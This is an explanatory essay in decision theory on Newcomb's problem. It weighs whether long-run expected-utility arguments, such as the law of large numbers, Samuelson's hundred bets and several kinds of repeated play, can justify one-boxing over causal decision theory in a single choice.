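# Whether long-run expected utility can justify departing from causal decision theory in a one-shot choice

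## Newcomb's problem and two ways to compute expected utility

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she does not know exactly what will result from her choice. The standard answer is that she should maximise expected utility. She assigns a number to how much she values each possible outcome (its utility), multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each act, and picks the act with the highest total.

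Philosophers disagree about which probabilities belong in that sum. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Under its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on being chosen, which counts the good outcomes an act merely indicates as well as those it causes. The two theories agree about most everyday choices, but they can disagree when somebody has predicted the agent's choice and set the payoffs accordingly. In the best-known such case, people who follow EDT end up much richer on average. Philosophers have long disputed, mostly using this one example, whether that gives anyone a reason to depart from CDT in a choice she will face only once.

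### The problem and its payoffs

The physicist William Newcomb invented the example. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick's 1969 essay on it, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", drew many replies.

An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast her choice, and it put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this, and she knows that nothing she does now can change what the opaque box contains.

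| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor is good but fallible, with an accuracy of 90%. Nozick gave no figure and wrote only of "enormous confidence" in the predictor. The 90% comes from Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, who wanted a number to calculate with. (Both of Nozick's boxes were opaque, too, but making one transparent leaves the structure alone.)

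Accuracy here means the probability that the prediction was correct, given the act chosen. Schmidtz and Wright credit Isaac Levi with the point that this differs from being right in 90% of the forecasts of each kind. Suppose a predictor forecasts that 10 out of 100 people will take one box and the other 90 will take both, and is right about 90% of each group. Then 18 people take one box, nine from each group, and only half of them find a million. In the running example, by contrast, nine in ten one-boxers find a million and nine in ten two-boxers find an empty box.

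People tend to find the answer obvious, but they disagree about what it is. Nozick reported that the people he asked split almost evenly, and that many on each side thought the other side was being silly. Slate recounts that readers of Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* favoured one box by 5 to 2. Professional philosophers lean the other way, with 39% choosing both boxes and 31% choosing one in a 2020 survey.

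### The evidential and the causal formula

An act is what the agent does at one moment, given what she then knows. A state is a full description of how outcomes depend on her acts, and her acts have no causal influence on which state holds. The philosopher David Lewis called these states dependency hypotheses and built his 1981 version of CDT on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes his version alongside competing ones.

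Two states matter in Newcomb's problem. In one, the agent would get $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,001,000 by taking both. In the other, she would get nothing by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both. These states are the two columns of the table, but under the definition we must read each column as a claim about what would follow from each act.

Write K for a state, AK for doing act A in state K, u for utility and Pr for the agent's own probabilities. The evidential value of an act is

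V(A) = Σ_K Pr(K | A) u(AK)

and its causal value is

U(A) = Σ_K Pr(K) u(AK).

The letters come from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who in 1978 used V for an act's value as news and U for its efficacy in getting the agent what she wants. The two differ only in their probabilities. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem* (edited by Arif Ahmed), describes V as conditional expected value and U as unconditional expected value. To compute V, the agent supposes that she has performed the act and asks how probable each state would then be. To compute U, she uses the probability she gives each state now, which is the same for every act because no act of hers can influence the state.

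Let utility equal dollars. The evidential values are then

V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

So by EDT she should take one box, and by a wide margin.

For the causal values she needs the probability that the opaque box is full. Call it p.

U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

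Taking both boxes comes out exactly $1,000 ahead, whatever the value of p. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, derive the same result for any beliefs the agent might have about the boxes' contents, provided she knows that her choice does not causally affect those contents.

The agent's estimate of p depends on how likely she thinks she is to take one box. If she thinks either choice is equally likely, p is 0.5, and the causal value of taking one box is $500,000, compared with $501,000 for taking both. If she is almost sure she will take one box, p is close to 0.9 and the values approach $900,000 and $901,000. If she is almost sure she will take both, they approach $100,000 and $101,000. The predictor's skill therefore greatly affects how much money she expects to have, but the difference between the acts is always $1,000.

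EDT's recommendation depends on the predictor's accuracy. If that accuracy is a for both acts, V(one box) is $1,000,000 × a and V(both boxes) is $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × a. EDT therefore recommends taking one box when a is greater than 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance.

| Accuracy | V(one box) | V(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
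| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The theories therefore disagree once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, which is barely better than a coin toss. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) shows that, in general, they disagree when the predictor's accuracy, averaged over the two acts, exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million.

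Lewis used the low threshold to construct a more realistic version of the problem. Two people in separate rooms are each offered $1,000, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other declines the thousand. Neither can affect what the other does, but if they think even slightly alike, each one's choice is evidence about the other's. Each then faces a Newcomb problem with the other person in the predictor's place. A prediction need not precede the choice, or be made at all. The problem requires only some process that correlates with the agent's choice and that she cannot influence.

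When the predictor never errs, as at the far end of the table, some people who would otherwise take both boxes take only the opaque one. Schmidtz and Wright note that Nozick was one of them. But the causal calculation is the same at 100% accuracy as at 90%. As long as the agent has no influence over what is in the opaque box, she gets $1,000 less by leaving the transparent one behind.

### The dominance argument

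The case for taking both boxes can be made without the formula for U. The opaque box is either full or empty. If it is full, taking both boxes gets the agent $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, she gets $1,000 instead of nothing. Taking both therefore dominates taking only the opaque box, meaning that it does better in every state, and the argument is that nobody should choose a dominated act.

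Dominance reasoning can fail when an agent's act influences which state obtains. Spencer and Wells describe a moviegoer who parks her car and meets an extortionist, who will smash her windshield unless she pays him $10. If the windshield is going to be intact, she is better off not having paid, and the same is true if it is going to be smashed. But she should pay, because paying keeps the windshield intact and a new one costs $1,000. Two-boxers rely on the narrower principle that an agent should not choose a dominated act when she knows that she has no causal influence over the states.

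The same restriction rules out a different way of drawing the table. Schmidtz and Wright consider columns headed "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken". One-boxing pays $1,000,000 in the first column and nothing in the second, while two-boxing pays $1,000 and $1,001,000. Neither act dominates in this table, and weighting the columns at 90% and 10% gives one-boxing an expected $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. But these columns are not states in the sense CDT requires, because once the forecast exists, the agent's choice determines whether it was correct. Using them in the formula for U therefore gives the evidential answer, not the causal one.

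*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives another argument for taking both boxes. Imagine that the agent has a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants her to get as much money as possible. The friend will advise her to take both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty. The agent knows this before hearing the advice, so if she follows EDT, she acts against what she knows a better-informed friend would tell her.

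One-boxers can accept the arithmetic and grant that the agent has no causal influence over the box, but they deny that causal independence is enough to make dominance reasoning safe. The state still depends probabilistically on the act, since a full box is 90% likely given one-boxing and 10% likely given two-boxing. On the evidential view, that dependence matters whatever its source. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, traces the disagreement to two kinds of conditional. One-boxers rely on "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", which is very probably true. Two-boxers rely on the counterfactual that if the agent were to leave the transparent box behind, she would end up with $1,000 less than she gets by taking both, which is also true. They disagree about which conditional should guide a choice.

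Nozick used an example to push people towards the second method. Joe does not know whether Stu or Tom is his father. Stu died of an inheritable disease that is genetically linked to a bent for academic life. Joe would like to be an academic, but he reasons that if he becomes an athlete instead, he is less likely to be Stu's son and so less likely to fall ill. Schmidtz and Wright report that Nozick thought it would be wild to decide on that basis, since Joe cannot change who his father is. Lewis accuses the evidential theory of this mistake, which he calls "managing the news", in *Causal decision theory* (1988), a reprint of his 1981 paper.

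The example is persuasive but not conclusive. It shows that an agent can have evidence she would be foolish to act on, but a one-boxer may answer that Joe's case differs from Newcomb's in a relevant way. EDT also has the advantage of not needing the notion of causation, which is notoriously hard to define, and Lewis himself granted that the noncausal theory is "simple, elegant, powerful, and conceptually economical". Spencer and Wells defend taking both boxes on grounds other than dominance, because they think that even the restricted dominance principle fails in some other cases.

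### One play and many

Everything so far concerns a one-shot choice, which the agent makes only once and whose outcome affects no later prediction or choice that she cares about. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* writes this condition into the story. The predictor never plays with the same person twice, and the transparent box burns up if the agent leaves it, so nobody else can collect the $1,000 later. Without some such condition, a causal decision theorist might well leave the $1,000 behind too, in order to influence what the predictor expects of her next time. The condition concerns only this agent's future, so the predictor may have played with thousands of other people before her, and her confidence in the 90% may rest on how those games went.

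Both formulas rank acts, which differ from policies and dispositions. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each situation the agent might face, such as "take one box whenever a reliable predictor offers the choice". A disposition is the lasting feature of an agent that makes her follow a policy and that a predictor can detect. The agent had not yet acted when the predictor filled the opaque box or left it empty, so the predictor could detect only her disposition.

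If many people each play once against the same predictor, the one-boxers will average about $900,000 and the two-boxers about $101,000, which are the evidential expected utilities of the two choices. A causal decision theorist can predict those averages as well as anyone. She can also see that, in the only game she will ever play, she will leave with $1,000 more if she takes both boxes than if she takes one. Do the averages give her any reason to take only one?

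## What a long-run average says about a single choice

People often defend maximising expected utility on the grounds that a good bet may lose once, but someone who keeps taking similar bets will almost certainly come out ahead. Buchak's *Decision Theory* traces the rule to Blaise Pascal's letters to Pierre Fermat on how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game, and counts its results over repeated trials among its attractions. If repetition justifies the rule, the one-boxer appears to have a simple and strong case, since her average is far higher than the two-boxer's. Her case depends on what the mathematics behind those averages establishes, and on what else she needs to apply it to a single choice.

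### The law of large numbers

Suppose an agent plays a gamble n times. Write X₁ for her payoff on the first play, X₂ for her payoff on the second, and so on, and write μ for the expected payoff of a single play. Assume that the plays are independent, so that the result of one does not alter the probabilities in another. Assume also that they are identically distributed, so that each offers the same payoffs with the same probabilities, and that μ is finite. Then the weak law of large numbers holds. For any margin ε greater than zero,

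Pr( |(X₁ + … + Xₙ)/n − μ| < ε ) → 1 as n → ∞.

By the weak law of large numbers, the probability that her average payoff falls within any fixed margin of μ, however small, approaches 1 as the number of plays grows. By the strong law, the running average converges to μ with probability 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* presents William Feller's (1968) long-run argument for expected utility, which relies on both laws.

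The average varies less as the number of plays grows because good and bad luck partly cancel. If a single play has a standard deviation of σ (roughly, the typical distance of a payoff from the mean μ), the average of n plays has a standard deviation of σ/√n. For a one-boxer facing a 90% accurate predictor, σ is $300,000, so her average has a standard deviation of $30,000 over 100 plays and $3,000 over 10,000. A two-boxer's payoffs have the same spread, but around a mean of $101,000. The standard deviation of the total, by contrast, is σ√n, so it grows with every play and reaches $3 million after 100.

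Each condition can fail. Buchak's version of the St. Petersburg lottery pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each term adds 50 cents to the expected payoff, so the expected payoff is infinite and the average has no finite number to approach. Independence fails in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of repeated courses of antibiotics. A patient who is still ill after one course is more likely to stay ill after the next, because the first may have helped resistant bacteria spread.

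The argument also assumes that payoffs add up across trials, which the theorem does not establish. The theorem holds for any quantity with a finite expectation, but an agent has reason to care about her average only if she cares about her total, and only if a prize adds the same amount of utility whatever she has won elsewhere. Money usually fails the second condition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, $10 million won over ten games of roulette is not worth ten times as much to a person as $1 million won in one. The running example sets this difficulty aside by letting utility equal dollars.

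Where the conditions roughly hold, long-run reasoning can be very profitable. The textbook chapter *Decision Theory* describes Cash WinFall, a Massachusetts lottery in which a large enough jackpot pushed the expected value of a ticket above its price. On one day in February 2005, a $2 ticket had an expected value of $5.53. On a single day in August 2010, a group led by an MIT student bought about 700,000 tickets for $1.4 million and collected about $2.1 million. Somebody who bought one ticket on such a day had the same expected profit per ticket as the group, but far less reason to be confident of making a profit.

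### Peirce's two packs of cards

In *The Doctrine of Chances* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce treated probability as belonging to a kind of inference that people repeat indefinitely. An individual inference is either right or wrong, so on this view probability has no meaning for a single case in itself. He then described a man who must draw one card from one of two packs. One pack has 25 red cards and one black, and the other has 25 black and one red. A red card will bring him eternal happiness, and a black one everlasting misery.

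Peirce thought it would be folly to deny that the man should draw from the mostly red pack. But the man draws only once. If he gets the black card, no later draw can make up for it, and it doesn't help him that 25 out of 26 people in his position would have been saved. Since he has no long run, we are surer that he should choose the mostly red pack than we are of any explanation that appeals to his own long run.

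Peirce argued that logic requires people to identify their interests with those of an unlimited community, which will face risky choices without end. A man who draws only once can then appeal to the community's long run instead of his own. This is a demanding requirement, and a thoroughly selfish man seems to have just as good a reason to pick the mostly red pack. Many later theorists avoid the problem by interpreting probability as a person's degree of confidence. The man can then prefer the mostly red pack because he is much more confident of drawing red from it, without imagining any further draws.

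Choosing a career or a spouse is a milder case, since people make such choices only a few times, and the possible outcomes and their probabilities differ each time. Zhao concludes in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that the simple long-run argument is incomplete because it needs a principle linking what an agent ought to do on one occasion with what would happen over many. Without that principle, one might reasonably think the long run is irrelevant to a choice that nobody will repeat.

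Zhao also objects that a probability of 1 is not certainty, since a fair coin could land tails forever. A defender may answer that such an improbable event can safely be ignored. But a risk-averse person disputes how much weight unlikely bad outcomes should get, so the defender risks assuming what they need to prove.

### Samuelson's colleague and the hundred bets

Even when the repetitions are real, their implications for a single play are not obvious. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson recalled offering some colleagues a bet over lunch. Each could call a coin toss, winning $200 if right and losing $100 if wrong. One refused because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain. But he said he would accept 100 such bets, since the law of large numbers would make him virtually sure to come out ahead.

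He was right about the odds. The hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000, and Stefánsson's *Is risk aversion irrational?* puts the chance that they lose money at about 1 in 2,300. Samuelson nevertheless proved that someone who maximises expected utility cannot accept the hundred bets if they would refuse a single one at every level of wealth the series might bring them to.

This is easiest to see by starting from the last toss. After 99 tosses the colleague's wealth is between $9,900 below and $19,800 above where it began. At any level in that range he would rather not bet again, so including the hundredth bet lowers the expected utility of the package. The same reasoning applies to the ninety-ninth bet and to each one before it. Although each toss has a positive expected gain in money, it lowers his expected utility, so the full series of a hundred lowers it too.

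Samuelson thought his colleague had confused adding risks with subdividing them. With a hundred bets at these stakes, the colleague could lose $10,000. With 100 bets of $2 against $1, he could lose at most $100 and would very likely gain. Insurance also subdivides risk, by spreading the same ships among more owners. As bets are added, the law of large numbers makes the average result per bet more predictable, but the colleague wins or loses the total, and the spread of the total keeps growing.

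Samuelson's proof depends on the assumption about wealth, and he warned that somebody who would accept the single bet when richer might well accept a long series of them. Other economists have found the colleague's preferences so sensible that they count the proof against expected utility theory. Stefánsson quotes Matthew Rabin calling Samuelson's conclusion "crazy". Stefánsson himself thinks the argument rests on a principle called Event-Wise Dominance. If, for each result a package of bets could have, a person would rather keep that result than add one more bet to it, the principle requires her to prefer the package without the extra bet. Somebody who cares about the riskiness of the whole package can reject this, because a bet that is unattractive when added to any settled result may be attractive while the other bets are unsettled.

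For an expected utility maximiser, a long run gives no independent reason to take a single bet. If the plays are independent and their utilities add up, repetition makes the average easier to predict but leaves the expected utility of each play unchanged.

### Single choices within a lifetime of choices

In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, Thoma (2019) argues that a person in the colleague's position should not consider each bet in isolation, because she will face many other risky choices, from how to invest her savings to whether to trust an unreliable train. Thoma examines agents who follow Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which lets a cautious person give less weight to good outcomes when they are unlikely. With the weighting Thoma uses, such an agent values one of Samuelson's bets at −$25 and a package of 100 at about $4,005, and she would accept any package of three or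 more.

Suppose she is offered the hundred bets one day at a time. If she picks the best plan for the whole series and sticks to it, she accepts every bet. Decision theorists call this resolute choice. If she instead decides afresh each day, predicting what she will do later, she refuses the last bet, therefore the one before it, and so on back to the first, and gives up an almost certain gain. Thoma argues that resolute agents who consider their lives as a whole will act approximately as expected utility theory recommends, even in small single choices.

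Zhao reaches a similar conclusion about moral decisions. Zhao argues that all but extraordinarily risk-averse people would want to follow expected value throughout a long enough series of decisions, even if the decisions differ. To the extent that this preference about the series should guide a single choice, they should follow expected value each time. Wilkinson replies in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* that there are many exceptions. For instance, theories that allow for risk aversion can still depart from expected value when the stakes are particularly high or the agent is near the end of her life. Wilkinson adds that these long-run arguments depend on resolute choice, which is controversial.

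A one-time choice involving a million dollars is probably high-stakes for most people, so Wilkinson's exceptions may apply to it. Even if they do not, Thoma's argument would not tell the agent in Newcomb's problem which box or boxes to take. She will face plenty of unrelated gambles later in life, so the argument might persuade her not to worry about the 10% risk that one-boxing leaves her with nothing. But Thoma, Zhao and Wilkinson debate how much risk should count once we know how probable each payoff is under each option, and EDT and CDT disagree about those probabilities.

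### Expected utility from axioms

Many decision theorists justify expected utility by axioms about preference, without appealing to the long run. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among lotteries obey certain axioms, we can assign utilities to the prizes such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. One requirement is transitivity, meaning that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. In 1954 Leonard Savage derived probabilities as well as utilities from a person's preferences among acts.

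This approach suits single choices because Peirce's man needs only a coherent set of preferences, which he can have on the day of his one draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports two main objections. The first is that some preferences that break the axioms seem perfectly reasonable. The second is that a person whose preferences fit the axioms may not have the beliefs and desires that the mathematical representation assigns to her, since other representations would fit her preferences too.

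But the axioms do not support either side over Newcomb's problem. Savage's formula yields U as long as the agent describes the states correctly, while Richard Jeffrey's theory, which rests on a theorem by Ethan Bolker, yields V. Buchak reports that Brad Armendt proved a representation theorem for causal decision theory in 1986, and that James Joyce proved one covering both theories in 1999. Someone who appeals to the axioms instead of the long run therefore has a reason to maximise expected utility in a one-shot choice, but she still has to decide between V and U.

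### How the same theorem yields both V and U

The law of large numbers leaves her with the same decision, and a short derivation shows why. Suppose an agent performs the same act A on each of n plays, and write fₙ(K) for the fraction of those plays on which state K holds. Her average payoff is

Σ_K fₙ(K) u(AK).

Since V and U differ only in their probabilities, only the fractions can separate them here. Suppose that on each play some process selects the state independently of the other plays, and that K comes up with a fixed probability q(K). By the law of large numbers fₙ(K) approaches q(K), and the average therefore approaches

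Σ_K q(K) u(AK).

If q(K) is Pr(K | A), this limit is V(A). If q(K) is Pr(K), the same for every act, the limit is U(A).

Suppose the opaque boxes are drawn from urns. In the evidential long run, one-boxers and two-boxers draw from different urns. Nine in ten boxes in the one-boxers' urn are full, compared with one in ten in the two-boxers' urn. In the causal long run, everyone draws from the same urn, and the share of full boxes in it equals the agent's probability that her box is full.

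| Share of opaque boxes that are full | Long-run average, one box | Long-run average, both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for one-boxers, 10% for two-boxers | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 90% for everyone | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| 50% for everyone | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 10% for everyone | $100,000 | $101,000 |

The theorem applies to all four rows. It requires plays to be independent of one another, but it does not require the act and the state to be independent within a play, which they are not in the first row. The law of large numbers cannot decide between EDT and CDT because an agent has to choose the sampling frequencies before she can apply it. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a one-boxer and a two-boxer appeal to the same theorem and arrive at these two readings of "the long run".

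Both readings recommend the same act in the classical examples. Samuelson's coin is just as likely to land heads whether or not the colleague bets on it. In Peirce's case, a state specifies which card the man would draw from each pack, and his choice of pack is no evidence about that. Pr(K | A) therefore equals Pr(K) in both examples, so V equals U. Even if we find long-run reasoning convincing in these cases, they give us no grounds for preferring one reading in Newcomb's problem, where the two recommend different acts.

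A one-boxer will object, correctly, that only the first row describes Newcomb's problem. If half the boxes are full for everyone, the predictor is right only half the time, and if 90% are full for everyone, it is wrong about nine two-boxers in ten. Causal decision theorists also use the first row to forecast what one-boxers and two-boxers will earn. But they think an agent should compare her options by working out what a given collection of boxes would have paid under each act, and they use a common urn to do this.

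Each side can therefore accuse the other of assuming its conclusion. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes this charge against one-boxers who score a decision rule by its expected payoff under ordinary conditional probabilities. He argues that scoring a rule this way is just checking whether it conforms to EDT, so an argument that starts there assumes EDT. A two-boxer who starts from a common urn has likewise assumed CDT. Schwarz grants that the original appeal to repetition did not seem to have such a premise, because it starts from the observation that one-boxers do better.

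### One play and many at 90% accuracy

A one-boxer is not guaranteed to earn more than a two-boxer in a single play. Suppose one person takes one box and another takes both, each playing once, and the predictor's errors are independent. The two-boxer can earn more in two ways. With probability 0.1, the predictor is wrong about her and she gets $1,001,000, which is more than any one-boxer can win. With probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, the predictor is right about her but wrong about the one-boxer, so she gets $1,000 and the one-boxer gets nothing. The total probability that she earns more is 0.19.

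If each of them plays n times, with n no greater than 1,000, the two-boxer's extra thousands add up to no more than the contents of one full box. She therefore ends up with more than the one-boxer exactly when she finds at least as many full boxes, which happens only if the predictor gets at least half of its 2n forecasts wrong.

| Plays each | Probability that the two-boxer earns more in total |
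|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.052 |
| 3 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.0016 |
| 10 | 0.000007 |

The probability that the two-boxer is richer keeps falling towards zero as the plays accumulate, because the one-boxer earns an average of $799,000 more per play. After ten plays each, the two-boxer is extremely unlikely to be ahead.

These figures compare two people who open different boxes. If we compare the two acts on the same boxes instead, taking both yields $1,000 more on every play. Which comparison a real series of games would resemble depends on who plays, what the players remember, and how the predictor makes each new forecast.

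## What repeated play can mean

There are at least five ways to repeat Newcomb's problem. They differ in what the agent's choice can influence, and so in what her choice in a single play has in common with her choices in the series.

| How play repeats | CDT recommends | EDT recommends | Who ends up richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor learns from the agent's earlier choices | One box until a known last round, then both | The same | People who take one box until the last round |
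| One agent plays causally separate rounds and forgets each one | Both boxes | One box | One-boxers |
| One agent plays after the predictor has made all its forecasts | Both boxes | One box | One-boxers |
| Many people play once each | Both boxes | One box | One-boxers |
| The contents stay the same while the act varies | Both boxes | Both boxes | Two-boxers, by $1,000 a play |

### A predictor that learns from earlier choices

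One simple predictor always predicts that the agent will repeat her last choice. If she took one box, it fills the opaque box for the next round, and if she took both, it leaves the box empty. The agent knows this rule and remembers her choices.

Taking one box costs her $1,000 now, just as in the one-shot game. But it also causes the opaque box to hold $1,000,000 in the next round. Let w be the weight she gives to a dollar in the next round, compared with a dollar today. It may be less than 1 because she is impatient, or because there may not be another round. By CDT she should take one box whenever

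w × $1,000,000 > $1,000,

which means whenever w is greater than 0.001. We can ignore the rounds after the next one, because her next choice will replace this one as the basis for the predictor's forecast.

Even a small chance of meeting the predictor again can give a causal decision theorist a good reason to leave the $1,000. If she thinks the chance is 1%, and cares about future money as much as present money, taking one box has a net expected benefit of $9,000.

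In a round that she knows is the last, w is zero and she should take both boxes. She still has a reason to take one box earlier, because doing so in the second-to-last round fills the last round's box, whatever she then does with it. Suppose there are 100 rounds and the first round's box is full. She makes $100,001,000 if she takes one box 99 times and then takes both, $100,000,000 if she always takes one box, and $1,100,000 if she always takes both.

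EDT gives the same advice. The agent remembers her previous act, so she already knows what is in the opaque box, and her present choice gives her no further evidence about it. The theories would disagree in the final round only if she had forgotten her previous act. Taking one box would then be evidence that she had taken one box before, and therefore that the opaque box was full.

We can also make this predictor fallible, so that it fills the box 90% of the time after she takes one box and 10% of the time after she takes both. Taking one box now raises the expected contents of the next box by $800,000, and the threshold for w rises slightly, to 0.00125. People who always take one box average the same winnings per round as they would in the original problem, and so do people who always take both. An observer who saw only the winnings could not tell whether the players' choices had caused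 the later boxes to be full.

A causal decision theorist who takes one box against this predictor is still following CDT, because she gives up $1,000 to cause a much larger gain in later rounds. A single play has no later rounds, so she could not receive that gain. The two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue agrees that she should take one box if her choice would influence later predictions, but she thinks a series of such games is irrelevant to a game she will never play again.

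### The comparison with a repeated prisoner's dilemma

This difference might explain why both answers to Newcomb's problem seem plausible. Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, starts from Lewis's observation that Newcomb's problem has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Taking one box corresponds to cooperating, and taking both boxes corresponds to defecting.

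Schmidt-Petri uses results from game theory to argue that a player should defect in a dilemma played once but cooperate in one repeated an indefinite number of times. Two-boxers are therefore right about the one-shot game and one-boxers about the repeated one. Nozick's story doesn't make clear which game the agent is playing, so a reader may find either answer attractive depending on which game she imagines.

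The analogy works well for the learning predictor. A predictor that expects the agent to repeat her last act behaves like an opponent who copies her last move, and cooperating with such an opponent makes sense as long as the future matters enough. Repetition without this copying would not be enough. If the predictor ignores her past choices and scans her brain afresh each time, a causal decision theorist has no reason to take one box in any round, however many there are.

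Repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma either. If one player will defect in every round regardless, the other does best to defect in every round too. And if both players are rational and know which round is last, the standard argument is that they will defect in that round, therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the first. This backward reasoning doesn't apply to the learning predictor's predictions, because the predictor follows a fixed rule and has no payoffs of its own.

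Schmidt-Petri also uses the game's symmetry to explain the predictor's success without assuming a supernatural predictor. Two players who both want to maximise their payoffs will behave alike, so we should expect the prediction to match the choice. This explains only part of what Newcomb's problem assumes. In the one-shot game, two such players both defect, so the predictor correctly forecasts that the agent will take both boxes. But the problem also assumes that someone who took one box would probably find a million dollars, and the symmetry between two players who both defect doesn't explain why.

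The proposal is plausible as an account of people's first reactions. Someone who usually deals with people she will meet again may well bring a concern for her reputation into the story. We could test this by checking whether fewer people choose one box when the story explicitly rules out another round. But the proposal can't explain the whole dispute, because EDT recommends taking one box even when there is certainly no other round.

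### Separate rounds and forecasts made in advance

Suppose that one agent plays many rounds, but nothing she does in one round affects the predictor's forecast in another. Before each round, the predictor scans her brain, forecasts her choice with 90% accuracy and fills the box accordingly. After each round, someone wipes her memory of it.

In each round, taking both boxes earns the player $1,000 more than taking one and does not affect the other rounds, so CDT recommends taking both every time. EDT recommends taking one. After 100 rounds, someone who always takes one box will have about $90 million, compared with about $10.1 million for someone who always takes both. Unlike in the game with the learning predictor, a causal decision theorist can foresee the larger total and still think she should take both boxes in every round.

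Because her memory is wiped, she has the same information in every round. If she remembered 99 rounds of taking one box, she would have strong evidence about her own disposition before she chose again. Taking both boxes might then look like an unusual lapse that the predictor had probably failed to foresee, in which case it would no longer be good evidence of an empty box.

She may also expect to choose the same way each time, since she reasons from the same starting point. Taking one box now is evidence that she takes one box in the other rounds and that most of those boxes are full too. If she cares about the total, this is an additional reason to take one box under EDT, but not under CDT, because her present choice does not influence the other choices or boxes.

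Gallow's one-boxer argues that by taking one box, a player makes it more likely that she will face a good long run. The two-boxer replies that if earlier choices do not affect later forecasts, the predictor could make every forecast at the beginning. In a game of 100 rounds, all 100 opaque boxes could then be sealed and lined up in a room before the player makes her first choice. However many of them are full, she will leave with $100,000 more if she takes the transparent box every time than if she never does. On the two-boxer's view, one-boxing can only give her evidence that many of the boxes are full.

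Moving the forecasts to the start changes neither theory's advice, but it makes it harder to think that an agent earns her later millions through her choices in the early rounds. A one-boxer can accept this, as the one in the dialogue does, and still hold that an agent should want evidence that she is facing a good row.

The effect of repetition, however, depends on how the predictor makes its mistakes. If it makes a separate forecast for each round and its errors are independent, the law of large numbers applies and a one-boxer's average approaches $900,000. If it instead makes a single forecast and fills all 100 boxes or none of them, someone who takes one box every time averages $1,000,000 with probability 0.9 and nothing with probability 0.1. Her expected average is still $900,000, but adding more rounds does not bring the two possible averages any closer together.

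Memory would matter even more in this version. Once the agent had opened the first box and found a million dollars, she would know that the other 99 were full. Her later choices would no longer be evidence about their contents, so under EDT as well as CDT, she should take both boxes from then on.

### Many people playing once each

The original story seems to involve a population rather than one person playing repeatedly, since the predictor's record comes from games with other people. Each person plays only once, and no player's choice affects what any other player finds. Among the kinds of repetition that could take place with an accurate predictor, this one is the closest to a one-shot choice.

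Suppose 1,000 people take one box and 1,000 take both, and the predictor is right about exactly 90% of each group.

| | 1,000 one-boxers | 1,000 two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full | 900 people get $1,000,000 each | 100 people get $1,001,000 each |
| Opaque box empty | 100 people get nothing | 900 people get $1,000 each |
| Average | $900,000 | $101,000 |

The one-boxers are much richer as a group. But among people with a full box, the two-boxers got $1,000 more, and the same is true among people with an empty one. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because 90% of the one-boxers had full boxes, compared with 10% of the two-boxers.

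EDT recommends taking one box in this case and CDT recommends taking both, for the same reasons as in the original problem. An evidential decision theorist takes the bottom row to describe what the agent should expect for herself given each choice. A causal decision theorist compares the acts within a row, because the agent is already in one of those rows and cannot move to the other.

### The same contents with different acts

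A two-boxer can also imagine a repetition that holds the boxes' contents fixed and varies only the act. The agent takes one box, the room is restored exactly as it was, and she then takes both. One-boxers and two-boxers therefore face the same mix of contents, and taking both boxes earns $1,000 more than taking one on every play.

Gallow's two-boxer proposes that something like this is the right way to compare two people. She would take the long run that a one-boxer can expect to face and ask how much someone who took both boxes would have earned in it.

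But the dialogue's characters later discover a problem with this comparison when they consider a different game. If we hold the contents fixed, the predictor can't also be reliable about the alternative act. The one-boxer objects that an agent who knows she is predictable shouldn't be guided by a long run in which she isn't predictable.

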